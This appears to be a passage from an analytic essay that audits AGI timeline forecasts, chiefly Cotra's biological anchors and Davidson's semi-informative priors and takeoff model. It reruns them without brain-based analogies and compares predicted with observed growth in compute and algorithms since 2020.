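Each row is an analogy with AGI as the target. For the first, Davidson listed 11 scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years. The list contains only successes, so it makes success look more likely than it is. The estimate of 1/300 assumes a 25% chance of success within 100 years, in an attempt to correct for this. The third row rests on two events. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, from a study by AI Impacts, but proving a theorem is the least like building AGI. On the 0-to-4 scale used earlier, the conjectures might get a 3 for source data and a 1 for similarity, while the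 ambitious technologies might get a 1 for data and a 2 for similarity.

This prior draws its analogy from the history of technology instead of from brains and evolution. That may be an improvement, because comparing AI with other research projects doesn't depend on AI computing the way a brain does. But removing every analogy would mean removing the 1/300 as well, which would leave something like Laplace's 1/2.

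Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) says that the choice of reference classes makes a very large difference to the conclusions. The summary also mistakenly gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. His input is 0.33%, and 4% is the resulting probability by 2036. A modeller who used 4% as the input would get about 15% by 2036.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* even calls the whole approach useless, arguing that a "first trial" is not a clear event and has no sensible probability. The objection has some force if 1956 is taken literally as the date of the first trial. Davidson anticipates this and replies that the results depend on the distribution over total effort, not on whether research consists of separate attempts. He also tested models in which AGI requires several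 steps in sequence. These models gave much lower probabilities of AGI in the early years, but after 50 years they agreed with the simple model to within about a factor of two, provided both gave the same chance of success in the first century.

Another test is to apply the prior to other technologies. A commenter on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argues that it should work for others in the same reference classes, such as mind reading or halting ageing. Davidson's second reference class is a partial check. Suppose that scientists have pursued ten transformative technologies for 50 years each without success. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives an expected 0.28 successes in the next decade, and 1/100 gives 0.63. Davidson expected fewer than 0.5, which counts against 1/100. He also suggested testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected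 to be important, which would provide better evidence than his intuition about the next decade.

### Updating on failure

With a prior over compute, a training run that fails to produce the AI rules out every requirement up to the effective compute it used, so the auditor deletes that part of the distribution and scales up the rest. Cutting off the log-uniform prior at 6e28 FLOP, the earlier estimate of effective compute in 2025, leaves 12.2 OOMs and lowers the chance that the requirement is below 1e30 from 21% to 10%. For the prior built as a product of two factors, that chance falls from 9% to 6%. The cutoff also replaces the lower endpoint, which came from the brain, with a measurement on AI, though no measurement can yet replace the upper endpoint.

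Failure has opposite effects under the two approaches. Under the log-uniform prior, the first OOM above 1e27 has a 7% chance of success. If compute reached 1e34 without success, the next OOM would have a 14% chance, because only seven would remain before the limit. Under Davidson's rule for compute, each failure is evidence that AGI is harder, so the chance of success in the next OOM would fall from about 2.2% in 2020 to 1.9% after seven more OOMs of failure. The disagreement comes from the upper endpoint. As compute approaches the evolution limit without success, forecasters should raise their estimate for the next OOM only if they trust that limit, and otherwise lower it.

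A forecaster can hold both views by giving the limit less than full weight. If the requirement has a 10% chance of exceeding 1e41, failure up to 1e34 raises that chance to 18%. Davidson updates in the same way on the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. An initial 20% chance of impossibility grows to only 23% by 2020 if the first-trial probability is 1/300, but to 67% if it is 1/10, because 64 years of failure would then be much more surprising.

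The same method applies to uncertainty about the first-trial probability. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. Updating on the absence of AGI by 2020 would change the weights to 7%, 36% and 56%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 5.4%. Leaving the weights equal would give 9.5%, because it ignores the evidence against 1/10 from the years without AGI.

Failure is weak evidence when the initial probability is low. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success in the next year was 1/364 after 2020 and will be 1/370 if 2026 ends without AGI. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6% over the same period, almost entirely because fewer years remain. Davidson concludes that decades of failure can't by themselves justify a very low probability of AGI soon. A sceptic also needs a low initial estimate, which comes from the reference classes.

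The rule also uses no information about AI except whether AGI exists. Davidson lists this as a weakness and thought in 2021 that it made the near-term probabilities too high, because the best AI systems were still far from AGI. By late 2026, the omitted evidence suggests the probabilities are too low. OpenAI's agents complete almost half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but the calendar-year rule counts 2026 as one more failure, the same as 1957.

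## Rerunning the models without the borrowed numbers

After replacing a borrowed number with a measurement or an ignorance prior, an auditor reruns the model and compares the new forecast with the original. Some published runs come close to doing this, and simple arithmetic can approximate the results of other reruns.

### The procedure

1. Reproduce the published forecast with its original inputs.
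2. Replace one analogical input and leave the others alone.
3. Replace all the inputs that share its analogy.
4. Replace every analogical input in the model.
5. In each run, keep the correlations between inputs and discard draws that contradict what AI can do now.
6. Report the median, the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the share of draws in which the event never happens.

The third step matters because inputs interact. In the Full Takeoff Model, estimates about the brain affect the training compute requirement, the effective FLOP gap and the compute needed to run a human-level AI. The last of these is 1e16 FLOP per second, the same as Cotra's brain-based figure. At that rate, a training run of 1e36 FLOP uses enough compute to run 10 trillion copies of the AI for about four months. A run of 1e31 FLOP uses enough for only 100 million copies over the same period, and a run of 1e28 enough for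 only 100,000. Davidson warns that below 1e28 there may be too few AIs to speed up research much. An auditor who lowers only the training requirement therefore makes the compute needed to run each AI more important.

An auditor also has to judge which correlations to keep. Davidson assumed a medium correlation between the compute requirement and the effective FLOP gap. Part of that correlation is arithmetical, since the gap can't be larger than the distance from existing AI to full automation. The rest comes from the idea that full automation may need training on very long tasks, which Cotra supported partly with evolution. An auditor who removes the evolutionary analogy should keep the arithmetical limit and run the model with and without the rest of the correlation. To preserve a correlation when a distribution changes, the auditor can match ranks, so that a draw at the 20th percentile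 of the old distribution becomes the 20th percentile of the new one. Davidson suspects that he set his correlations too high, which would exaggerate the most extreme results.

Davidson's simulation discards a draw as impossible, and draws the inputs again, if it implies that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. It does not redraw the compute requirement, because Cotra had already accounted for the limits of existing AI and adjusting for them again would count the same evidence twice. An ignorance prior does not account for those limits, so an auditor who uses one has to let the simulation redraw the compute requirement too.

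Those thresholds date from 2023. OpenAI's agents now complete almost half of the company's shorter research tasks, so an auditor should reject draws in which AI can do almost no research. Draws can also assume that effective compute grows too slowly. At the rate Davidson expected, it would have grown by 3.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in the six years after 2020, but it grew by about 6.2. Discarding only the draws that are too fast would make the forecast later than the evidence supports.

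### The Full Takeoff Model with a lower requirement

Davidson ran the simulation 10,000 times with his adjusted version of Cotra's distribution, which has a median of about 1e36 FLOP, and again with a distribution centred on about 1e31. The second distribution is a more aggressive judgement, not an ignorance prior, but comparing the two sets of results shows how the model responds when the borrowed number changes.

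| Result | Median requirement 1e36 | Median requirement 1e31 |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation, 10th percentile | 2029.6 | 2027 |
| Full automation, median | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| Full automation, 80th percentile | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| Full automation, 90th percentile | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |
| Takeoff, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

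Takeoff here is the time from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. It gets shorter partly because a lower requirement limits the gap between those two levels, and developers can cross most of a smaller gap by using a larger share of existing chips. For tasks in AI research and chip design, the median takeoff falls only from 4.3 years to 3.7.

Lowering the requirement brings the 10th percentile forward by less than 3 years and the 80th by 26, so the spread shrinks by more than half. The range narrows because the requirement has moved closer to the present, which is not a sign of better knowledge, since neither run contains more evidence than the other.

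The takeoff figures also leave out every draw in which full automation comes after 2100. This excludes at least a tenth of the draws in the 1e36 run but far fewer in the 1e31 run, so the two takeoff columns describe different selections of draws. An auditor should report how many draws each run excludes.

About 10% of the draws in the 1e31 run put full automation before 2027. Removing them moves the median from 2033.7 to about 2035, the old 55th percentile. Removing the draws in which compute grew too slowly would make the median earlier, but the published percentiles don't show by how much.

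Changing the compute requirement by a factor of 100,000 moves the median forecast by only ten years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that modest changes in biological estimates can shift such forecasts by decades, which is true of the late percentiles but not of the median. The review also says that the parameters Davidson added to Cotra's framework dominate the output, but Davidson ranks the compute requirement first for takeoff speed.

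Changes to the equations can matter as much as changes to the borrowed number. Davidson reports that, with the same distribution for the requirement, the Full Takeoff Model gives a median of 2043 and Cotra's model gives 2053. One reason is that the Full Takeoff Model lets AI make up for less training by running longer on each problem, which by itself brings Davidson's best-guess date forward by about five years. The evidence for this feature comes from AI systems, such as an OpenAI experiment on mathematics problems in which generating 100 solutions and picking the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger.

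### Keeping only one of Cotra's anchors

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander reports that Cotra's forecast barely changes if it keeps only the medium-horizon anchor, which is based on the human brain with a horizon of hours to days, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The weights given earlier confirm this, since they produce an average requirement of about 10^34.8 FLOP across the anchors, compared with a median of about 10^34.5 for the medium-horizon anchor. The difference equals about half a year of growth at the rate Cotra expected.

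This test removes several analogies but keeps the one most of the others depend on. Removing all five anchors that use the brain's speed leaves only the evolution anchor, at 1e41 FLOP, and the 10% chance that the requirement is even higher. The forecast then moves at least 11 years later. So Alexander's test shows that the brain-based median doesn't depend much on the other anchors, but not what the forecast would be without the brain. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* leaves open whether averaging many anchors worked as intended or was "just good luck".

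The median alone would also hide a large change in the spread. The full set of anchors runs from 1e28 to 1e41 FLOP, and a single anchor covers much less of that range.

### An illustration with an unknown requirement

This calculation illustrates the method and is not a forecast. GPT-3 used about 3e23 FLOP in 2020. If effective compute has since grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, the rate Alexander takes from data for 2020 to 2025, it reached about 4.5e29 FLOP by mid-2026. No AI trained so far can do all cognitive tasks, so the requirement must be higher.

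Suppose the requirement is log-uniform from 4.5e29 to 1e41 FLOP. The range covers 11.3 OOMs, and its midpoint is 5.7 OOMs above the present level. Effective compute grows by 1.03 OOMs a year, so it reaches the midpoint after 5.5 years, around 2032. If the upper end is 1e50 FLOP instead, the midpoint is 10.2 OOMs away and the median date is around 2036.

| Requirement | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
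|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform up to 1e41 | 2027 | 2032 | 2036 |
| Log-uniform up to 1e45 | 2028 | 2034 | 2039 |
| Log-uniform up to 1e50 | 2028 | 2036 | 2044 |
| Davidson's rule for compute, no upper end | 2032 | 2070s | After 2400 |

Under a log-uniform prior with constant growth, every year is equally likely until effective compute reaches the upper end. The chance per year is about 9% if the upper end is 1e41 and about 5% if it is 1e50. The median therefore depends entirely on the two endpoints, and each OOM added to the upper end delays the median by about six months.

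The upper end of 10^41 FLOP comes from counting nematodes' computation, so the forecast of 2032 still contains a biological analogy. Using Davidson's borrowed median of 10^36 as the exact requirement gives late 2032, less than a year later. The two results are close because the midpoint between present AI and the evolution estimate happens to be about 10^35.3 FLOP, which is near Davidson's median. An auditor who reported only that the forecast hardly changed would make the brain-based number look unimportant, even though another number from biology had replaced it.

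The last row of the table applies the compute version of Davidson's semi-informative prior to effective compute, which gives only a 10% chance by 2032. That prior relies on the history of other technologies, so this change replaces one analogy with another and moves the median by about 40 years.

These dates also look more precise than they should. Astral Codex Ten gives Cotra's original forecast as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. By contrast, the log-uniform prior up to 1e41 puts the middle 80% of its probability within nine years, even though it is supposed to represent ignorance. The range is this narrow because the illustration treats the growth rate and the upper end as certain, and because fast growth covers many orders of magnitude in a few years. A full rerun would draw the growth rate from a distribution too.

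*Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current pace of compute growth beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then. If the growth rate of effective compute, measured in OOMs a year, halves in mid-2029, then with an upper end of 1e41 the median moves from 2032 to 2034, and with an upper end of 1e50 it moves from 2036 to 2043. AI that speeds up its own development would make these dates earlier.

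### Not knowing the returns to research

The same exercise for the returns to research (r) gives a probability instead of a date. This is the chance that r is above 1, in which case AI research done by AI can keep accelerating. Forethought's range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. Suppose an auditor accepts this range but has no view about where r lies within it.

| What the auditor treats as equally likely | Median r | Chance that r is above 1 | Same chance for 0.32 to 5.2 |
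|---|---|---|---|
| Every value of r | 2.0 | 81% | 86% |
| Every ratio of r (log-uniform) | 1.2 | 58% | 59% |
| Every value of 1/r | 0.72 | 33% | 28% |

Both r and 1/r are natural ways to describe returns to research, since 1/r is the number of times research must double for each doubling of efficiency. A uniform prior over r gives more weight to high returns than a uniform prior over 1/r does, so the prior depends on how the problem is described.

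A log-uniform prior treats the two descriptions alike, which is a good reason to prefer it here. But Forethought's range runs from a third of its central estimate (0.4) to three times that estimate (3.6), so the prior's median is the central estimate itself, 1.2. Keeping the range therefore brings back the estimate that was discarded. Forethought based that range on computer vision, so the 58% still depends on frontier AI research resembling computer vision.

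The last column uses a wider range, from the value for US economic productivity to the value for graphics chips. Widening the range hardly changes the log-uniform result, but it increases the gap between the other two priors' results from 48 to 58 percentage points.

The choice of equation can matter even more. If compute for experiments and research labour have an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, Ho and Whitfill's adjustment divides r by three, so progress accelerates only if the original r is above 3. Within Forethought's range, the chance that r is above 3 is 19% if r is uniform, 8% if it is log-uniform and about 3% if 1/r is uniform. An auditor who varied only the prior would miss this effect, so the final run should also replace borrowed equations where an alternative exists.

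### Partial discounting

An auditor may think that an analogy is weak but not worthless. Partial discounting represents this by mixing two distributions:

mixed probability = w × analogical probability + (1 − w) × ignorance probability

Here w is the weight on the analogy, from 0 to 1. A simulation uses the analogical distribution in a share w of the draws and the ignorance prior in the rest. If runs with each distribution already exist and differ in nothing else, the auditor can mix their results without rerunning the model.

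In this example, the analogical distribution is log-uniform from 1e32 to 1e37 FLOP, between the medians of Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon brain anchors. The ignorance prior is log-uniform from 4.5e29 to 1e50 FLOP, and growth stays at 10.7x a year.

| Weight on the brain | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2028 | 2036 | 2044 |
| 10% | 2028 | 2035 | 2044 |
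| 25% | 2028 | 2033 | 2043 |
| 50% | 2029 | 2032 | 2042 |
| 100% | 2029 | 2031 | 2033 |

Giving the brain-based distribution a 25% weight moves the median more than halfway from the ignorance result to the brain result. The brain-based distribution concentrates its probability within 5 orders of magnitude, while the ignorance prior spreads over 20, so even a small weight on the former adds a lot of probability near the middle. The 90th percentile hardly moves until the weight is large. An auditor who reported only the median would therefore exaggerate the effect of a 25% weight on the forecast as a whole.

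When several inputs share an analogy, the simulation should sample once per draw whether the analogy holds and apply the result to all of them. Suppose three inputs each have a 25% chance of using a brain-based estimate. If the simulation samples separately for each input, at least one uses the brain-based estimate in 58% of draws, and in most of those draws the brain counts as a good guide to one quantity and a useless guide to another. Separate models can also share an analogy. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) points out that the Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* both took their compute requirement from the biological anchors method. Averaging their forecasts therefore does not reduce reliance on the analogy.

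The weight can change as evidence arrives. Davidson gave initial weights of 30% each to rules that count years, researchers and compute, and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then updated these weights to reflect that AGI hadn't been built by 2020, just as he updated the weights on different first-trial probabilities. He says he chose the initial weights by intuition, and any auditor who discounts an analogy will have to do the same.

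The failure to build AGI so far can increase the weight on Cotra's brain-based distribution. Only one of her anchors, with 5% of the weight, has a median below 4.5e29 FLOP, so a rough calculation puts the chance of no AGI by that amount of compute at 95% under her distribution. Under Davidson's log-uniform prior, which starts at 1e21 FLOP, the chance is 65%. This evidence raises a 25% weight on Cotra's distribution to 33%. Cotra had already considered the limits of AI in 2020 when choosing her distribution, so some of this increase counts the same evidence twice.

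For the growth of AI efficiency, Tadepalli averages four measurements and draws from a single distribution around the result. One measurement, 0.09 a year, has a sixth of the weight in that average, but the distribution almost never produces a value so low. A mixture would instead pick one of the four measurements for each draw and sample from that measurement's range. By a rough calculation, 57% of draws would then meet the efficiency condition for an explosion, compared with Tadepalli's 56%. The geometric average considered earlier cut this to about a third because one very low estimate pulls down every draw, whereas in a mixture a doubtful estimate affects only its own share of the draws.

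### Whether weak analogies deserve any weight

Yudkowsky's objection to the biological anchors implies giving them zero weight. In a passage quoted in Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he expects the estimates to be "wildly inapplicable" to whatever method first produces AGI, since that method may not have the properties the estimates describe. If he is right, the brain-based distribution is unrelated to the true requirement, and including it makes the forecast look better informed without improving it.

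Yudkowsky also suspects that the method has enough adjustable parts to produce whatever date its users find comfortable. He cites Platt's law, a half-joking rule that every AI forecast puts strong AI 30 years away, which is where Cotra's median fell. Karnofsky answers that past forecasts don't fit the rule very closely. His own median was 40 years away, and some people who used the same report had medians of 15 years or less, so people can use the method and reach different dates. His reply answers the objection based on Platt's law but supports the complaint about adjustable parts.

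Karnofsky treats the anchors as a tool for moving away from a starting point, such as conventional wisdom or a semi-informative prior. They should have the most effect on someone who has little other evidence. He doesn't think they give people who expect AGI soon on other grounds a reason to change their minds. This fits partial discounting, since the weight on an analogy should fall as direct evidence about AI accumulates.

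The record of earlier brain-based forecasts supports using the brain to argue that AGI was likely within several decades, but gives little support to any particular median. AI Futures Project describes how the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive by 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted the late 2020s. Karnofsky, who gives Moravec's first prediction as 2010 to 2020, finds it impressive compared with the common view at the time that AGI was nowhere close. But the method has produced dates from 2010 to 2050, so it can't distinguish one decade from the next.

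Alexander argues for using fallible forecasts "lightly", as small updates that turn near-total uncertainty into partial uncertainty. He also warns against treating a model's flaws as a reason to assume that nothing unusual will happen, because the error could be in either direction. In the illustration, for example, dropping the brain estimate delays the median forecast for AGI if the upper end is 1e50, but hardly changes it if the upper end is 1e41.

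The dispute has little practical effect when the brain-based distribution gets a low weight. A 10% weight moves the median by about one year, less than the uncertainty about the upper end of the ignorance prior. For larger weights, an auditor can calculate the weight at which a decision would change. Suppose a funder will start a project only if the chance of full automation by mid-2031 is at least 30%. In the example above, the ignorance prior gives 25% and the brain-based distribution gives 56%, so the mixture reaches 30% when the brain-based distribution has a weight of about 15%. The funder then only has to judge whether the analogy deserves more weight than that.

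## Which inputs caused the forecast errors since 2020

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was in the early 2050s, and Davidson's for full automation of cognitive work was 2043. Many forecasters now expect both milestones sooner, but neither has arrived, so nobody knows how wrong the dates are. The growth rates used in the forecasts are easier to judge, because researchers have tracked spending, chips and algorithms since 2020.

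### Predicted and observed growth

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander compares the forecasts with Epoch AI's data, relying on John Crox's 2025 report card on the Full Takeoff Model. Alexander puts observed growth in effective compute at 10.7x a year, combining 3.6x for physical compute with 3.0x for algorithms, and writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6x in total.

That last figure is doubtful. It is identical to the observed growth of physical compute, so Alexander may have taken it from the wrong part of the table. Crox gives 2.5x for Davidson's original settings, but this seems to allow for hardly any improvement in chips. Rebuilding the forecast from the model's own inputs gives about 3x:

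| Growth per year | Full Takeoff Model before the wake-up | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.9x | 2.4x since 2016; 3.5x since 2020 |
| FLOP per dollar | About 1.25x | 1.35x to 1.6x |
| Physical compute | 2.4x | 3.6x to 5x |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.24x | 3x |
| Effective compute | About 3x | 10.7x to 15x |

The 1.9x combines 3% growth in the world economy, 19% growth in the share of output spent on chips, and 55% growth in the share of chips used for the largest run. The figure for FLOP per dollar assumes that cumulative research spending grows 4% to 5% a year, with returns to research of 5.2. A compute requirement ten times too high makes the forecast date 2.1 years too late at growth of 3x a year, compared with 1.8 years at Alexander's 3.6x.

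Estimates of observed growth also vary. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) finds that costs grew 2.4x a year from 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. In November 2026 Epoch AI put annual growth since 2020 at 3.5x for costs and 5x for physical compute, with a range of 4x to 6x for compute. As a rough check, GPT-3 used 3e23 FLOP in 2020 and xAI's Grok 4 used about 5e26 in 2025, which implies growth of about 4.2x a year.

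Longer training runs accounted for about a third of the growth in compute, or roughly 1.5x to 1.7x a year. Alexander lists run length as something the forecasters ignored, but Davidson's formula for Open Philanthropy includes it indirectly. The formula has no separate term for run length, but it counts dollars spent on FLOP, so a longer run appears as higher spending. The 3.5x growth in costs also includes run length, because the cost of a run depends on how many hours it uses each chip. Multiplying the 3.5x by growth in run length would count run length twice.

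Training runs may soon stop getting longer. If they did and nothing else changed, growth in physical compute would fall from 5x to about 2.9x a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips. Keeping chips busier has added little so far. Epoch AI estimates the gain at 1.1x a year, based on only 22 models.

### How much each error moved the date

The simple division used for Davidson's requirement of 1e36 FLOP shows the effect of each correction. GPT-3 was 12.5 orders of magnitude short of that requirement in 2020.

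| Inputs | Effective compute grows by | Years to gain 12.5 OOMs | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.0x | 26 | 2046 |
| Physical compute corrected to 3.6x | 4.5x | 19 | 2039 |
| Algorithms corrected to 3.0x | 7.2x | 15 | 2035 |
| Both corrected | 10.8x | 12 | 2032 |
| Both corrected, with physical compute at 5x | 15x | 11 | 2031 |

Algorithmic progress was the larger source of error. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for about 70% of the shortfall in growth if physical compute grew 3.6x a year, and about 55% if it grew 5x. This largely supports Alexander's view that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast close to current ones. Correcting only algorithmic progress moves the forecast 12 years earlier, and correcting only physical compute moves it 7 years earlier, but correcting both moves it only 14 years earlier, so the years can't be divided neatly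 between the two inputs.

Alexander also reports that the Full Takeoff Model gives a date of 2030 when Crox reruns it with Epoch AI's numbers. The growth rates are only part of the reason. Crox made two changes:

| Change to the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth of compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Compute requirement cut from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

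The 2030 date is Crox's average across scenarios, most of which assume that growth slows. To get the lower requirement, Crox judged that the best AI of late 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research tasks and estimated its effective compute at about 1e27 FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms. He then added Davidson's estimate of the distance from that level to full automation. That estimate is partly based on comparisons between brains, so the updated model still contains a biological analogy. If the starting level is 1% of tasks instead and the distance is two orders of magnitude larger, the requirement rises to 1e35 FLOP.

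Correcting only the measured inputs moves the model's date by about five years. The rest of the change depends on a judgement about how much research AI could already do. Crox's most aggressive scenario, full automation by the end of 2026, has almost certainly failed.

### The image-classifier estimate

Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress came mainly from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They retrained leading image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and stopped each one when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, from 2012. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and each pass took half as much compute.

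The starting point affects the result slightly. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and counting only those passes reduces the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown's main figure is that the compute needed halves every 16 months, so algorithms become about 1.7x as efficient each year.

Cotra also considered evidence from outside AI. The time that commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months, and an older survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. She chose a halving time of two to three years for transformative AI. She reasoned that large groups of researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody can yet measure progress on an AI that doesn't exist. Such an AI might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.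 Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment.

The adjustment caused about a third of the error in algorithmic progress, again on a logarithmic scale. It lowered forecast growth from 1.7x to about 1.3x a year, while the observed rate was 3x. Keeping the 1.7x would have moved the date in the simple calculation from 2046 to about 2041. Davidson chose his returns to software research to be consistent with Cotra's discount and repeated much of this error.

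Image classifiers are AI systems, so the 1.7x is a measurement on AI and not an analogical input. But it measures how quickly the training compute needed for an old level of performance fell, and Cotra needed that rate for much larger and more capable systems. An audit should therefore record the measurement and the extrapolation separately. On the 0-to-4 scale, the data might get a 3, since the experiment was careful but covered few models. The similarity to frontier training should get only a 1.

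Alexander blames the difference between easy and hard tasks, arguing that researchers had already found most of the simple improvements for a task like AlexNet's, while many remained for frontier AI. The choice of image classification probably mattered less than his argument suggests. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) also studied image classifiers, but estimated the effects of time and compute statistically instead of fixing performance at AlexNet's level. It found that algorithms doubled effective compute about every nine months, or 2.5x a year. The 95% interval is 3.6 to 25 months, which corresponds to annual growth of 1.4x to 10x. Cotra's rate of about 1.3x is just below that range.

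Training scale may explain more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructs for 2023 levels of compute to the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. The benefits of both changes grow with scale, so a small image classifier would miss most gains of this kind. The estimated rate of progress also depends heavily on which older algorithm researchers use for comparison, and the 88% relies on extrapolation.

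If algorithms improve mainly at large scale, the forecast errors for compute and algorithms are not independent, and treating algorithmic progress as a simple multiplier can mislead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure this progress as whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. In an extreme example from the paper, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. If compute grows 1,000-fold and then stops, algorithms can add at most another factor of 1,000. Part of the growth credited to algorithms since 2020 might therefore have depended on the growth in compute. Another explanation in the paper is that developers found algorithms suited to large scale because they were building large systems.

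Even the observed 3x is uncertain. It comes largely from models released between 2012 and 2023, so much of the evidence for faster progress predates Cotra's forecast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates gains of 4x to 8x a year from two families of language models, depending on the family and the method. One of its 95% intervals runs from 1x to 10x, and its data are too limited to test whether the rate changes with scale. If algorithms improved 5x a year and physical compute grew 3.6x a year, effective compute would grow 18x a year.

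The record also doesn't settle why algorithms improved faster than Davidson expected. Crox reproduces the 3x annual improvement by keeping the returns to research at 1.25 and raising growth in research input to 2.4x a year. Keeping Davidson's input growth of about 19% a year would instead require returns of about 6.3. Both corrections match past growth, but they give very different forecasts once AI does the research. Crox's correction fits the other evidence better, since Tadepalli's estimate from staff numbers at AI companies also implies that research input grew 2.4x a year.

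Cotra's model understated this uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, objected that it used single values for algorithmic progress and the rate at which compute gets cheaper, instead of distributions that change over time. The model gave the compute requirement a range of many orders of magnitude but allowed no random variation in the growth rate that turned out to be most wrong. It gave a less than 10% chance of AI arriving as early as current median forecasts predict.

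### Older forecasts based on the brain

Moravec's 1988 forecast had the opposite problem, since it projected computing power well but gave a bad date for AI. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he expected supercomputers to reach 10 trillion operations per second by about 2010, which was also roughly his estimate for the human brain, based on the retina. Yudkowsky writes that Moravec "just about nailed" the supercomputer forecast and gives 2008 as the actual year. It was probably earlier, since Japan's Earth Simulator ran at about 3.6e13 FLOP per second in 2002. Human-level AI did not follow, although a single V100 chip now runs at ten times Moravec's figure for the brain.

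Yudkowsky explains the failure by arguing that the date depends on three unknowns: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AI takes at that level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate only the first. Cotra's model also estimated the other two, and its largest measured error was in the third, algorithmic progress.

Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts, which pointed to the late 2020s, currently look better. The AI Futures Project considers the record of brain-based forecasts surprisingly good compared with what other people probably expected at the time, while Yudkowsky calls the method a trick that never works. They are applying different tests. A forecaster could beat the conventional wisdom of 2000 just by taking the growth of computing power seriously, but Yudkowsky asks whether the brain comparison gives any reason to expect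 a particular date.

The first test also can't be scored properly yet. Kurzweil and Legg look accurate because their dates are close to those of current forecasters, such as Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 for an automated coder. If AGI arrives in 2028, the two forecasts will have the right date, but computers will have passed most estimates of the brain's speed many years earlier, so matching that speed will not have been what made AGI possible.

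### What the record can test so far

The years since 2020 provide a good test of growth in spending, chips and training compute, a rougher test of algorithmic progress, and a much weaker test of the compute requirement. Growing at 10.7x a year, effective compute passed 1e28 FLOP, the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor, in late 2024. Transformative AI didn't arrive, which counts against that anchor, but the anchor had only 5% of the weight in her forecast.

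Alexander goes further and considers the seconds-horizon anchor ruled out, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This confuses METR's time horizon with Cotra's, which is the length of each training sample. An AI might learn from short samples how to do long tasks. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7x a year, it will not reach the median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor (1e32 FLOP) until late 2028, or that of the medium-horizon anchor (3e34 FLOP) until early 2031. Failures at those levels would be much stronger evidence against the brain-based estimates than anything so far.

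If full automation arrived in mid-2030, effective compute at the same growth rate would be about 6e33 FLOP, within a factor of five of the medium-horizon median. Such a success would be harder to interpret than a failure, because large errors in brain speed, horizon and number of samples could cancel out and still give roughly the right total.

The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is further from being testable. Suppose that AI has taken over 1% of the economy's tasks and can do them without limit. The ceiling formula then limits the rise in output to 1.4% if σ is 0.3, or 2.6% if σ is 0.61. The difference is smaller than a normal year's growth and would probably be spread over several years. If AI had taken over 50% of tasks, the limits would be 2.7 and 5.9 times the original output, a difference that national accounts could detect.
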